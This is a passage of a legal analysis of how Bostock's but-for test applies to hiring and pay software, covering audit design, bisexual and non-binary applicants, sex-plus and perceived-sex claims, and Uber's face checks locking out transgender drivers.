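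Under *Bostock* that report would be wrong. Whether someone attracted to men is gay depends on that person's own sex, so the auditor should have recalculated the label when changing the person's sex. Two versions of a model can therefore treat every applicant identically, yet one can pass a simple audit and the other fail because the developer arranged the columns differently. To follow the majority's method, the audit has to keep the sex of the person's partner fixed and update any label that depends on both people's sexes.

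Comparing selection rates for men and women would not catch the problem either. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 50 in each group have a same-sex partner. The model rejects those 100 people for that reason and selects everyone else for an interview. It has selected 95% of the men and 95% of the women, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the Bostock majority read Title VII as protecting individuals, so rejecting equal numbers of men and women does not excuse the discrimination.

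The test works much the same way for a model that compares sex recorded at birth with current gender and penalizes a mismatch. If a transgender woman's birth record changes from male to female while her current gender stays the same, the penalty disappears. Gorsuch used this comparison for Stephens. It fits less neatly when a person's gender is neither male nor female, because he described a transgender person as someone with "one sex identified at birth and another today."

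A harder case is the fraud check described earlier, which rejects an applicant because her form says "female" and her license says "M". Had she been identified as female at birth, her license would presumably have matched, so the but-for test favors her. The difficulty is intent, because the employer wanted to catch false documents and its rule would also reject a woman whose license contained a typing error. She could answer that the rule on its face compares sex markers, so the motive does not matter under *Johnson Controls*. The employer would reply that a consistency check is not a sex rule, because it accepts both "male" and "female" as long as the documents agree. Her argument would be much stronger if the employer learned that the check was rejecting transgender applicants and kept using it. But *Bostock* concerned employers who set out to dismiss people for being gay or transgender,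 and a court could limit it to such cases.

### The form with one box

Software often acts on information that no recruiter has seen, and the justices discussed a similar problem involving paper forms. Alito imagined an employer that refuses to hire gay or transgender people but never learns whether a particular applicant is male or female. As a historical example, he noted that the U.S. military once required recruits to state on a form whether they were homosexual. He argued that an employer cannot intentionally discriminate on the basis of a characteristic it knows nothing about. At oral argument, the lawyer for the gay employees had conceded that a policy applied without knowing an applicant's sex might not be sex discrimination.

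The employers made the same point with a hypothetical application form. Applicants tick a box if they are gay or transgender, and someone else then removes anything that would reveal their sex. The Supreme Court majority responded by imagining a form with a single box for anyone who is "either black or Catholic." An employer who rejects everyone who ticks it may never know a given applicant's race or religion, but has still made hiring depend on both. Gorsuch concluded that liability depends on the rule the employer intentionally sets, "whatever he might know or not know about individual applicants."

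This analogy is imperfect, as Alito pointed out. Everyone who ticks the "black or Catholic" box is Black, Catholic or both, and Title VII forbids rejecting a person for either. But an employer can't tell from a ticked "gay or transgender" box whether the applicant is a man or a woman.

Gorsuch's second argument is better. He asked readers to write instructions for who should tick the box without using "man", "woman", "sex" or a synonym, and said it cannot be done. An applicant has to consider her own sex to answer, so her sex affects her answer, which decides the outcome of her application. Alito replied that the applicant may have to think about sex without the employer doing so. He is right that the employer cannot learn the applicant's sex from the tick. But an employer also could not learn an applicant's race from a tick beside "my spouse and I are of different races," and lower courts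 have held that penalizing employees for interracial relationships violates Title VII.

Alito discussed those rulings but not such a form. He explained them by the history of laws against interracial relationships, which served to keep Black people subordinate, and he saw no comparable history linking hostility to gay people with the subjugation of women or men. But if history decides the race cases, an employer's ignorance of an applicant's race cannot be a complete defense, so at least the argument from the employer's ignorance seems weaker than Alito made it sound.

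### When software supplies the tick

Now suppose software fills in the box. A vendor's program estimates from online behavior whether each applicant is gay, the hospital has told the vendor to reject anyone above a certain score, and no employee ever sees the scores. On the majority's reasoning, the result should be the same, because the hospital has intentionally made hiring depend on being gay and doesn't need to know any applicant's sex. It would be strange if an employer could avoid liability by automating the step that the paper form left to the applicant. A separate difficulty arises if the program is wrong and the rejected applicant isn't gay.

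Intent is harder to establish if nobody wrote the rule. Suppose the hospital trains a model on past hiring decisions made by recruiters who disliked gay applicants, and the model learns to lower the score of any man who mentions a husband. If the same sentence in a woman's application does not lower her score, sex is a but-for cause of his lower score. But the majority's answer to the one-box form relied on an employer "intentionally setting out a rule," and here the model learned the rule from data. *Bostock* did not decide whether someone's choice to train and use the model is enough intent, because the employers in that case had admitted their reasons. A rejected man would have a better case if the hospital had discovered the pattern and kept using the model.

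The evidence the software relies on also matters. If a screening model has learned to penalize the word "lgbt" in résumés, it will lower Daniel's score when he mentions volunteering for an LGBT group. A mechanical test would change his sex to female and keep the volunteering. His score may well stay low, since the model would penalize a woman for the same line, and the test would then find no sex discrimination.

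If the hospital had told its vendor to screen out gay people, and the vendor used this word to find them, the majority's reasoning would still apply, because the hospital would be targeting gay applicants and using the word only to detect them. Without such an instruction, the employer can say that the model penalizes a type of volunteering and treats men and women alike. Gorsuch wrote that Title VII does not prevent an employer from firing a woman for supporting the wrong sports team if it would also have fired a man for that. These two situations can be hard to tell apart. If the county had denied firing Bostock for being gay and said it objected only to his softball league, his lawyers would first have had to prove that the league was a pretext. An applicant rejected by a trained model may have no manager's remarks to offer as proof.

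### Is the but-for test really about causes?

Several discrimination scholars think the test itself is confused. *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, by Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, criticizes a hypothetical that the law professor Pamela Karlan put to the justices on behalf of Zarda and Bostock. Two employees, a man and a woman, tell their boss that they married a man named Bill over the weekend. The boss fires the man and congratulates the woman. If the act is "marrying Bill", both employees did it and the boss treated them differently, but if the act is "marrying someone of the same sex", only the man did it. A judge cannot determine from the facts alone which description to use.

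In *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, Kohler-Hausmann and Dembroff (2022) argue that the Court's but-for reasoning rests on deep conceptual errors and misapplies principles from tort law, the law of civil injuries. Gorsuch's traffic accident example helps explain their objection. A court can establish that a driver ran a red light, and that this was wrong, before it asks whether doing so caused the crash. In *Bostock*, the causal question was supposed to reveal whether the employer had done anything wrong. To answer it, a judge needs to know what it would mean for Daniel to be a woman and otherwise the same, which the test does not specify.

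Kohler-Hausmann and Dembroff also think that the errors tend to narrow discrimination law, even though the plaintiffs won in *Bostock*. This could happen with a model that penalizes career gaps. If an auditor changes a woman's recorded sex but leaves her five-year gap in place, her score stays the same. But a man with the same family and the same work history before his first child was born might never have taken those five years off, so holding the gap constant leaves out much of the effect that being a woman has had on her career.

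*Dimensional Disparate Treatment*, an article in the Southern California Law Review, makes the related criticism that without principled criteria for applying it, the *Bostock* test is "vacuous" rather than simple. In *Bostock Was Bogus* (2021), Mitchell Berman and Guha Krishnamurthi criticize the majority's method of interpretation. They argue that the text of Title VII does not compel the result, contrary to Gorsuch's claim, but that judges could justify it by weighing the text alongside other considerations. One can therefore reject Gorsuch's argument and still think the employees should have won.

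Andrew Koppelman, who has argued since the 1990s that discrimination against gay people is sex discrimination, is among the test's defenders. He calls the dissenters' arguments "subtractive moves", meaning attempts to remove from a statute something that its words cover. Much like the majority, he answers the orientation-constant comparison by saying that Title VII contains no exception for sex discrimination that also has another name.

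Katie Eyer's defense of the but-for test would have larger consequences for software. In *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law* (2021), she argues that courts have confused disparate treatment with intentional discrimination, and that the but-for test is a better foundation. Under that test, an applicant would only have to prove that a different sex would have produced a different outcome. A man penalized by a model for having a husband could then win on the model's scores alone, even if nobody intended the penalty. The obstacle is *Bostock* itself, in which Gorsuch repeatedly described the violation as intentional. Lower courts are unlikely to disregard all those references to intent.

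The critics are right that changing one variable doesn't settle what a court should hold constant. But the Supreme Court has made that choice for gay and transgender employees under Title VII, and lower courts have to follow it. Its reasoning applies most clearly to labels that nobody can define without referring to a person's sex. It applies less clearly to a career gap or a line about volunteering, which may be more common among women or gay people but means the same thing whoever has it. Gorsuch drew a similar distinction when he wrote that being gay or transgender is "inextricably bound up with sex" and not merely related to it "in some vague sense." Alito called that distinction arbitrary. A court would have to decide where to draw it for a model that has no column for sex or orientation but relies on hundreds of weak clues to both.

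## Are non-binary, bisexual and other queer people covered?

The majority in *Bostock* wrote only about "homosexual or transgender" employees and never mentioned bisexual or non-binary people. *Bear-stock* (Kipps, 2025) cites polling in which about 60% of LGBTQ adults in the United States identified as bisexual. An estimate in *They, Them, and Theirs* (Clarke, 2019) puts the number of non-binary people at roughly half a million.

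Under the but-for test, hypothetically changing a gay man's sex while keeping his attraction to men the same makes him a straight woman. The same change makes a bisexual man a bisexual woman, whom an employer who dislikes bisexual people would also reject.

### Bisexual applicants

Suppose Maria, a bisexual woman with a wife, applies for a job. Each of these three scoring models would reject her:

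| What the model penalizes | Maria's result | Result if only her sex were different |
|---|---|---|
| A partner of the applicant's own sex | Rejected | Interview |
| Any attraction to the applicant's own sex | Rejected for attraction to women | Rejected for attraction to men |
| Attraction to more than one gender | Rejected | Rejected for the same reason |

Under the first model, Maria has the same claim as a gay applicant, because a man with a wife would get an interview. If she had a husband, the model would not affect her.

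The second model is harder because Maria fails whatever her sex is, though for a different reason. Merrick Rossein's treatise on employment discrimination, which Kipps quotes, treats that difference as enough for sex discrimination, because the employer penalizes a bisexual woman for attraction to women, which it tolerates in men. Title VII's wording supports this argument, since sex need only be "a motivating factor", and this employer has to know Maria's sex to decide which attraction to hold against her.

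Kipps argues that Rossein's reasoning fails for the third model because it assumes that anyone hostile to bisexual people is also hostile to gay people. Some people accept both gay and straight colleagues but want bisexual ones to "pick a side". A gay softball league once stripped a team of its title for having too many "nongay" players, and three bisexual men sued. An employer with that attitude could discriminate without knowing anyone's sex. Kipps concludes that *Bostock* protects bisexual people only when an employer's hostility to gay people extends to them. The same reasoning leaves out asexual people, who are not attracted to any gender.

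One could try to avoid this result by defining a bisexual person as someone attracted to their own gender and to others, so that the definition refers to the person's own sex. Kipps replies that the employer could still say it would have kept an employee who was attracted to only one gender. That reply is weak, because *Bostock* does not let an employer avoid liability by naming a second cause. A better reply is that Maria would still be bisexual after the change of sex, whichever definition a court used.

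Probably few managers would accept gay applicants but reject bisexual ones, but software could do so even if nobody involved were hostile to bisexual people. A background-check tool might find a former husband and a current wife in an applicant's records and flag the file as inconsistent. If it flagged men and women with mixed histories alike, the but-for test would not show sex discrimination, because changing the applicant's sex would not change the result.

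### What would a non-binary person's sex change to?

Alex is non-binary, and a doctor recorded Alex's sex as female at birth. The *Bostock* majority assumed that "sex" means biological sex, so the obvious way to test for sex discrimination is to change Alex's sex from female to male. But Alex would still be non-binary, so an employer who rejects non-binary people would still reject Alex. Turning Alex into a man or a woman would change the result, but it would also change Alex's gender identity, which the majority kept fixed in its example.

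Severtson (2021), in *Let's Talk About Gender*, sets out the debate over whether anyone can describe a non-binary person without referring to sex. Rossein says no one can, and concludes that sex is inevitably a but-for cause when an employer fires someone for being non-binary. Ryan Anderson, a critic of *Bostock*, calls this kind of gender identity "utterly detached from sex".

Justice Gorsuch's challenge about the one-box form can help test these claims. Instructions for ticking a "non-binary" box would probably also need words such as "man" and "woman". However, a transgender woman has to compare her gender with her own recorded sex to know whether to tick a "transgender" box, whereas Alex only has to know that neither "man" nor "woman" fits. Since Title VII concerns "such individual's" sex, that difference favors the narrow reading.

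Kipps accepts that non-binary people have a claim if the employer objects to anyone whose gender departs from their sex at birth. Such an employer would reject Alex for not being a woman and would reject a non-binary person recorded as male for not being a man. As with Maria and the second model, the employer has to use the person's sex to decide whether to object. An employer who accepts transgender men and women and rejects only non-binary people doesn't need to use the person's sex.

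Another argument is that *Bostock* covers non-binary people because they are transgender. *Title VII's Hidden Agenda* (2021), which argues that the statute protects a person's autonomy over their gender, defines "transgender" to include people who are neither male nor female. That definition isn't enough by itself, because the Court protected transgender employees on the ground that firing someone for being transgender involves that person's sex, and the definition doesn't show that the same is true of firing someone for being non-binary. The argument should work better against an employer whose own policy groups non-binary and transgender people together.

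### Sex stereotyping

An older line of cases may help more. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm refused to make a high-performing woman a partner. Partners called her "macho," suggested a course at charm school, and told her to walk, talk and dress more femininely and to wear makeup and jewelry. The firm had looked favorably on other women who seemed feminine enough, so it objected to the kind of woman she was. The Supreme Court held that such remarks could show that her sex played a part in the decision. An employer who acts on the belief that a woman must not be aggressive acts because of her sex.

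Appeals courts later extended this reasoning. The Sixth Circuit held that the funeral home had stereotyped Aimee Stephens by expecting her to look and behave like a man. In Donald Zarda's case, the Second Circuit also treated it as a stereotype to expect people to be attracted only to the opposite sex. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court relied on the but-for test instead and did not say whether this expectation is a sex stereotype. Justice Alito thought it was not, because it applies equally to men and women.

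Severtson tests the stereotyping theory on Robin, a hypothetical non-binary employee who sometimes wears a beard with makeup or a skirt. Robin's employer fires them over their appearance. If the employer wanted Robin to look like a man because Robin's records say "male", the case closely resembles *Price Waterhouse*. A shrewder employer would say it doesn't care which gender Robin chooses, as long as Robin picks one and sticks to it.

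Severtson thinks this demand also rests on the stereotypes that makeup belongs to women, beards belong to men and everyone must be a man or a woman. But she concedes that courts could distinguish *Price Waterhouse*, because the firm there wanted Hopkins to conform to stereotypes about her own sex. The employer's explanation may also be hard to believe. Few managers who would fire Robin for mixing a beard with makeup would be content if Robin, who is recorded as male, shaved and wore a dress every day. Robin's lawyer could ask how the company has treated transgender women.

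Greenberg (2022) is more pessimistic in *Lessons from Bostock*. Her example is a feminine bisexual woman who has a male partner and whose employer objects to her orientation. Greenberg thinks the woman could have no claim, because she is neither gay nor transgender and nobody has stereotyped her. The last point is doubtful, because on the Second Circuit's reasoning, an employer who expects a woman to be attracted only to men is stereotyping her, however she dresses. The woman's success may depend on how far lower courts keep using that reasoning now that the Supreme Court has reached the same result on other grounds.

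### Sex-plus claims

In a sex-plus claim, the plaintiff alleges that an employer treats the same trait differently in men and women. In *Phillips*, the model case, a company hired fathers of young children but not mothers. Courts compare women who have the trait with men who have it, and if the employer penalizes only the women, sex must explain the difference. Many courts have limited these claims to traits a person can't change, such as race, or to the exercise of a fundamental right, such as raising children. In 2018 the First Circuit allowed a sex-plus claim based on sexual orientation, provided the plaintiff could show that gender was part of the reason for the discrimination.

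The outcome of Robin's claim depends on which trait the court uses for the comparison. If the trait is being non-binary, the court compares non-binary people recorded as female with non-binary people recorded as male, finds that the employer rejects both, and dismisses the claim. If the trait is wearing makeup, the court finds that the employer accepts it in women but rejects it in men.

Suppose a video-interview tool starts every applicant at 70 points and labels each face male or female. It subtracts 20 points for makeup on a face it labeled male or a beard on a face it labeled female. An applicant needs 60 points to get an interview.

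| Applicant | Software's label | Deduction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a beard | Male | None | 70 |
| Woman wearing makeup | Female | None | 70 |
| Robin, with beard and makeup | Male | 20 for makeup | 50 |
| Robin, with beard and makeup | Female | 20 for beard | 50 |

An auditor who switches Robin's label and compares the final scores will report that sex makes no difference. But the tool needs the label to make either deduction, and Robin would score 70 if it ignored gender. The audit fails because switching the label replaces one deduction with the other. A better audit would also remove the label and see whether the score changes. Severtson's argument from the sex-plus cases fits this tool well because the tool applies one standard to men and another to women, as the employer in *Phillips* did.

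It fits less well if the tool has no gender label and gives low scores to any face with both a beard and makeup. Robin could still argue that the model scores the combination low only because of stereotypes in its training data. The employer would answer that the tool treats everyone with that combination alike.

### What courts have decided

Severtson found no ruling by 2021 on whether Title VII protects non-binary people as such, and Kipps still treated the question as open in 2025. In *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming* (2020), a sex-plus case about older women, the Tenth Circuit acknowledged in a footnote that comparing male and female employees "assumes that sex is binary". The court left open how to handle claims by non-binary and intersex people.

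In *Wood v. C.G. Studios* (1987), a Pennsylvania case that Greenberg discusses, a company fired an intersex employee soon after learning that she had had surgery to modify her intersex appearance. The court, applying state law, gave "sex" its traditional meaning and ruled against her. Greenberg doubts that *Bostock* would have helped her, since being intersex does not make someone transgender. That seems too pessimistic, because intersex traits are variations in the bodily features that define biological sex. An employer who fires someone for having them would struggle to argue that sex was irrelevant.

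The fullest ruling on bisexual employees came from Texas, in a case called *Bear Creek* in the trial court and *Braidwood* on appeal. Bear Creek Bible Church and Braidwood Management, a company with nearly seventy employees, sued the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 2018, seeking a declaration that they could keep their policies on sexuality, dress and restrooms. No applicant or employee had accused Braidwood of discrimination under those policies, and Public Citizen, an advocacy group, objected that the employers were asking for legal advice instead of bringing a real dispute.

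The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2021) considered two theories of sex discrimination, "favoritism", which bars employers from preferring one sex over the other, and "blindness", which requires them to ignore sex altogether. The court decided that *Bostock* requires blindness only where the employer objects to a trait bound up with sex, such as being gay or transgender, and otherwise forbids only favoritism.

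On that basis the court held that employers may not exclude bisexual people, because a bisexual person is homosexual "to some extent". It also held that employers may not ban hormone treatment and genital surgery only for employees with gender dysphoria, the distress that can arise when a person's gender identity differs from their sex at birth. But the court upheld restrooms divided by biological sex, sexual conduct rules that apply equally to everyone, and Braidwood's dress code. The code requires men who meet customers to wear ties, forbids women to wear ties, and forbids men to wear skirts or nail polish.

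Kipps thinks the court made mistakes in both directions. On bisexual people, it treated homosexuality as a protected trait in itself, whereas *Bostock* protects gay employees only because their sex is part of the decision. On dress, it compared a man who wants to wear women's clothes with a woman who wants to wear men's. Under *Bostock*, the comparison would keep the tie and change only the wearer's sex, and the code then plainly treats men and women differently. The criticism of the dress-code ruling is persuasive as a reading of *Bostock*'s logic, though the Supreme Court expressly declined to rule on dress codes, and many appeals courts had upheld them before 2020. If the district court's approach prevailed, the designers of the video tool could defend their two standards as a dress code.

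None of these holdings still stands as a ruling on *Bostock*. In *Braidwood Management v. EEOC*, Judge Jerry Smith (2023) wrote for the Fifth Circuit that the employers could sue because they reasonably feared enforcement, and he called *Bostock* "delphic" about its scope. The court upheld the employers' religious exemption and threw out the nationwide classes of employers that the trial judge had approved. As Kipps explains, the court then did not need to rule on bisexual employees or dress codes, so it vacated those parts of the judgment and left both issues as "open questions".

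Government lawyers had told the Texas court that the Sixth Circuit had extended *Bostock* to a bisexual employee in *Breiner v. Board of Education*. The Texas court called this "a hasty reading". The Sixth Circuit had only told a trial judge to reconsider the dismissal of the claim.

### When the only options are "male" and "female"

Now suppose that Alex applies through an online form that requires applicants to choose "male" or "female". Alex ticks "female". The employer stores the answer, never uses it and treats Alex like every other applicant. Has the employer discriminated?

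Whether Alex has been misclassified depends first on whether the question is about sex or gender. If the employer wants to know the sex recorded at birth, "female" is accurate for Alex. The employer can then deny that it has misclassified anyone, as a federal agency would under Executive Order 14168. If the question is about gender, "male" and "female" are both false for Alex.

Even then, the but-for test helps Alex little, because a non-binary applicant recorded male at birth would face the same two wrong answers. A sex-plus claim fails for the same reason. Sex stereotyping fits better, because the form is built on the assumption that everyone is a man or a woman. But Hopkins was denied a partnership because of her employer's stereotypes, while Alex has lost only an accurate record. Title VII covers discrimination in hiring, firing and the "terms, conditions, or privileges of employment",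 and a court might well decide that an unused label affects none of them.

Alex's best argument is that "sex" in Title VII includes gender identity. If it does, giving men and women an accurate option but non-binary people none is different treatment because of sex. Severtson defends this reading by arguing that in 1964 people used "sex" for much of what they now call gender, and she notes that *Bostock* left the definition open. The argument has become weaker since she wrote, because the Supreme Court gave "sex" in Title IX a biological meaning in *B.P.J.* That decision doesn't control Title VII, but an employer would certainly cite it. Even if a court accepted the argument, Alex would have to show that the wrong label did some harm.

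So a form with only two options probably does not violate Title VII under current law if it has no other consequence. The answer could change if Alex left the question blank and the software discarded the application, because Alex would have lost the chance of a job. Kipps similarly argues that firing someone for breaking a dress code is a serious penalty, even if the code itself is lawful. The employer would reply that it discards every incomplete form, including those of men and women who object to the question. Alex could answer that men and women, unlike Alex, can fill in the form truthfully.

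An applicant with an "X" on a driver's license may have a better case. According to Clarke, by late 2018 eight states, New York City and Washington, D.C., allowed a non-binary marker on some identity documents. If the hiring software reads the license and rejects any marker other than "M" or "F", changing the "X" to "F" would get the applicant through, so the software would be acting on the field that the state uses for sex. The employer could still argue that "X" is not a biological sex, but it would have to explain why it was checking that field.

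Clarke argues against a single legal definition of sex or gender for every purpose, and describes three ways for the law to recognize non-binary people. The law can add a third category, stop classifying people by sex where it doesn't need to, or keep two categories and include non-binary people in them. On a hiring form, these could mean an "X" option, no question about sex, or letting Alex choose whichever of the two boxes fits better.

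An employer that wants to count its applicants by gender has a reason to add the third option, but a scoring model could then use the answer to lower Alex's score. If the employer only wants to rank applicants, it doesn't need to ask about gender, and dropping the question would spare Alex from giving a false answer, as long as the software doesn't then infer a gender from the video.

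## Is a person protected when the machine guesses their gender wrongly?

If a program labels a woman male and her employer pays her less because of that label, she would have a perceived-sex claim, one brought by someone who was treated worse because of the sex or gender others believed them to have, rightly or wrongly. The employer can object that Title VII bars discrimination because of "such individual's" sex, and that her own sex did not affect her pay.

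Managers rarely mistake an employee's sex, which may be why the leading cases on mistaken identity concern religion, race and national origin. Title VII lists those traits in the same phrase as sex, so the rulings should apply to sex too.

### How federal courts have split

To illustrate the problem, Flake (2016) imagines Ashley, who applies for a job at a school. The principal distrusts Mormons, wrongly assumes she is one and rejects her. Flake thinks there is a good chance that Ashley has no claim, even though Title VII expressly prohibits religious discrimination.

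In *Yousif v. Landers McClarty Olathe KS, LLC* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas dismissed all of Hubert Yousif's claims of discrimination based on perceived traits. Yousif alleged that a supervisor had called him an "Iranian terrorist" and a "Middle Eastern hitman", and he sued over both his actual and his perceived race, color, religion and national origin. The judge reasoned that Title VII protects only members of a protected class, and that Congress had covered mistaken perceptions in the disability statutes but not in Title VII. He also declined to defer to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which took the opposite view. The case was a poor test of the question because Yousif never stated whether he was Middle Eastern or whether his supervisors had only thought so.

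Two years later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland took the broad view in *Arsham v. Mayor and City Council of Baltimore*. Elie Arsham, a city engineer of Persian descent, said a colleague guessed that she belonged to the Parsees, an ethnic group in India, and told her he disdained them. She alleged that after he became her supervisor, he kept her out of meetings on her own projects, and that the department punished her for taking leave that it freely gave others. The city argued that Title VII does not cover perceived national origin. Judge James Bredar called this argument "superficially logical, but fundamentally abhorrent", because an employer who guessed wrong would then escape liability for the same injury.

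Bredar had two legal reasons for letting the claim go ahead. The first was a set of 1980 EEOC guidelines, which do not require the employer to know a worker's actual national origin. They don't address sex, so they would not help a woman whom software labels male. The second, which would help her more, was the "motivating factor" clause that Congress added to Title VII in 1991. That clause does not contain the words "such individual's". A pay formula that deducts money for the label "male" uses sex as a factor even when the label is wrong. A narrow reader could answer that Congress added the clause to deal with employers who have several motives, and was unlikely to have used it to widen the group of people who can sue.

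Bredar listed ten district court rulings that went the other way. He also cited three federal appeals courts in support, but their decisions fit his case less well than he suggested:

- In a Fifth Circuit case, harassers called a man born in India an "Arab". The court said he could sue over his own national origin even though they had named the wrong one.
- In an Eleventh Circuit case, harassers used slurs for an ethnic group to which the plaintiff did not belong. The court held that this did not necessarily protect the employer.
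- The Third Circuit did write that an employer who rejects an applicant he wrongly thinks is Muslim still discriminates on the basis of religion. But it was deciding a retaliation case under other statutes and used the Muslim applicant only as an analogy.

The Fourth Circuit, which hears appeals from Maryland, had upheld the dismissal of a claim based on being perceived as Muslim in 2011. Bredar could disagree because that opinion was unpublished and therefore not binding. The National Law Review describes another 2015 case, in which a federal judge in Michigan let a perceived-religion claim proceed despite six district court rulings against such claims.

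The Kansas court's first reason is the weaker one, at least for sex. Title VII has no list of protected sexes, and everyone has a sex. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled for a straight woman who said her employer had favored gay colleagues, and rejected a rule requiring members of majority groups to prove more than others. A woman whom software labels male therefore need not show that she belongs to a special class. The narrow reading must depend on the words "such individual's" and on the comparison with the disability statutes.

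### "Regarded as" and "even if inaccurate"

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 defines disability to include "being regarded as having such an impairment". If interview software inferred from an applicant's slow speech that he had severe depression, and the employer rejected him for it, he would have a claim under that act even if he did not have depression. Title VII has no equivalent phrase for a woman whom the same software labels male because of her voice.

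Lawyers who read Title VII narrowly say that Congress knew how to cover mistakes, as it did with the "regarded as" clause in the 1990 disability act, and chose not to do so here. Bredar answered that wording from 1990 is poor evidence of what legislators meant when they wrote Title VII in 1964. A disability law also needs such a clause because a person without a disability could not otherwise use it, whereas Title VII already protects people of either sex. But when Congress amended Title VII in 1991, it did not add a "regarded as" clause.

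Senator Jeff Merkley's *Equality Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Senate, would settle most of this question. It would define a person's race, religion or sex to include "a perception or belief, even if inaccurate" about that trait, and "sex" would expressly include sexual orientation, gender identity and sex stereotypes. The rule on mistaken beliefs would also apply to housing. LegiScan, a site that tracks legislation, lists the House version as pending in the Judiciary Committee. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

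Even this wording might not cover guesses made by software. A program that outputs "male" arguably has no perception or belief, and a manager who sees only a final score believes nothing about the applicant's sex. A court would probably attribute the label to the employer that chose to act on it. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding the word "classification".

### A woman whom software labels male

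Suppose a call center sets starting pay with software that guesses each new worker's gender from their voice. Men quit sooner in the company's records, so the software offers $22 an hour to people it labels female and $20 to people it labels male. Nora has a low voice, and the software labels her male. Over a 2,000-hour year, she earns $4,000 less than women it labels female.

| Worker | Software's label | Hourly pay |
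|---|---|---|
| Woman with a high voice | Female | $22 |
| Nora, with a low voice | Male | $20 |
| Man with a low voice | Male | $20 |
| Man with a high voice | Female | $22 |

The but-for test seems to go against Nora, because a man with her voice would also earn $20. But the same test would defeat a man with a low voice, since a woman with his voice would also earn $20. He plainly ought to win, because the company pays men less on the ground that men as a group quit sooner, which *Manhart* forbids.

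There are two ways to save the man's claim. One is to change his voice along with his sex, because most women have higher voices. He would then earn $22 as a woman, but Nora would still earn $20 as a man, so he wins and she loses. The other is to change only the software's label, and then both win. The second fits better with *Bostock*, where Justice Gorsuch compared two employees who differed in the employer's mind. The company's software labels Nora a man, and the company pays her accordingly. But a court that agreed with *Yousif* would dismiss her claim anyway.

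A sex-stereotyping claim would not help Nora much. She could argue that the software mislabeled her because she doesn't sound the way people expect a woman to sound, and that she therefore lost money for not sounding feminine enough. But the accounting firm in *Price Waterhouse* knew that Ann Hopkins was a woman and wanted her to act like one. Nora's employer has no view on how women should sound and would have paid a man with her voice the same.

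The narrow reading would also take protection away from the people gender software mislabels most often, such as darker-skinned women and transgender people. And it would make courts decide what a plaintiff's sex really is. Eisenstadt (2015), in *Fluid Identity Discrimination*, found that courts were generally confused or unwilling to extend protection when a plaintiff's race or gender did not fit a single category. If Nora's colleague Leo is a transgender man and the software labels him male, the label matches his gender identity but not his sex at birth. On the narrow reading, the company could defend its pay rule by arguing that Leo is legally female. If the law covers perceived sex, he only has to prove that the software labeled him male and that the label cost him money.

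### A straight man whom software infers to be gay

A hospital tells its vendor to reject applicants who are probably gay. Greg is straight, but the software flags him because his résumé mentions volunteering for an LGBT youth group, and nobody at the hospital checks the result.

Greg has a stronger claim than Nora because the machine is wrong about his attraction to women, not his sex. The hospital penalizes him for a supposed attraction to men that it would accept in a woman. His actual sex is therefore part of the reason for his rejection, so the statute's words "such individual's" don't bar his claim.

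Courts have been fairly receptive to claims like his. According to Justia's summary of *Roberts v. Glenn Industrial Group* (2021), a supervisor repeatedly called a diver's assistant gay and physically assaulted him at least twice. The Fourth Circuit revived his harassment claim because a man can sue if his harasser thinks he falls short of male stereotypes. The same court had let the perceived-Muslim dismissal stand in 2011. According to Pospis Law's *Plaintiff Sufficiently Alleges Sexual Orientation Discrimination Against Leg Apparel et al* (2020), a federal court in New York also rejected an employer's argument that the plaintiff had to allege he was not heterosexual to sue under Title VII.

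The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit gave the most detailed reasoning in *Michael Grabowski v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2023). Grabowski, a college runner who did not say he was gay, alleged that teammates used homophobic slurs against him almost daily. The court reasoned from Title VII to hold that Title IX covers perceived sexual orientation. It relied on *Bostock* and on the fact that the harassment rested on a stereotype that men should be attracted only to women, which a harasser can mistakenly apply to a straight man. Grabowski's harassment claim failed for now because he had not explained how the bullying harmed his education, but the court revived his claim that the coaches dropped him from the team for complaining.

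The Ninth Circuit also relied on a 2015 Supreme Court case about Abercrombie & Fitch, which had refused to hire a Muslim woman who wore a headscarf to her interview. The Court held that she could sue without proving that the company knew she needed a religious accommodation. But she was Muslim, so the case shows only that an employer can be liable for acting on a suspicion. It doesn't show whether the employer is liable if the suspicion is false.

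*Grabowski* may now be less secure as a ruling on schools, because the court assumed that Title IX and Title VII should have the same meaning, and the Supreme Court has since read "sex" in Title IX to mean biological sex. Its reasoning about employment doesn't depend on that assumption.

Title VII's protection of people who are misclassified matters a good deal. In an example from Gelman and colleagues, nearly three-quarters of the people whom a detector flagged as gay were straight. If Title VII covered only applicants who are gay, an employer that rejected everyone flagged would not be liable to the straight applicants.

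Greg's claim depends on the hospital's instruction. Without it, nobody would have stereotyped Greg or believed anything about him. He would then have the same difficulty as Daniel, whose score fell when he mentioned an LGBT group, and would have to show that the model was using those words as a proxy.

### A driver whose face does not match

Ride-hailing companies check drivers' photographs to stop people from sharing or selling accounts. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, reproduces a 2018 CNBC article on Uber's version, Real-Time ID Check. From September 2016, the app occasionally told drivers to pull over and take a selfie, which Microsoft software compared with the photo on file. If the two photos didn't match, Uber suspended the account while it investigated. Janey Webb started driving in October 2017, around the time she began her transition,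 and Uber suspended her account after her appearance changed.

The Los Angeles Times' *Uber blocks transgender drivers from signing up* (2021) describes more cases. Uber Eats locked out Adrian Escobedo, a transgender man in Bakersfield, California, on his first day. His license photo predated his transition, and his new photo showed a mustache and goatee. He resubmitted his documents at least twenty times before Uber permanently banned him for fraud. In his account for the ACLU of Southern California, Escobedo says he had stated on his application that he was a trans man. The ACLU wrote to Uber on July 1, 2021, and the company restored his account the next day. Monty Robinson, who had driven for Uber for more than a year, lost her account that August after using a new photo-update feature that Uber had promoted to transgender drivers.

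The lockouts are well documented. Five workers showed the newspaper written messages from Uber about permanent bans, and none of them had regained an account through the company's appeals process. Uber apologized to Escobedo and told the newspaper that misrouted requests sometimes caused a "regrettable customer experience" and that it was working to restore the other accounts. It also said it had handled about 1,800 requests to change names or photos. The reports don't establish how often transgender drivers fail these checks compared with other drivers, or whether software made the 2021 decisions. Webb's case involved an automated face check, but staff may have rejected the later photos.

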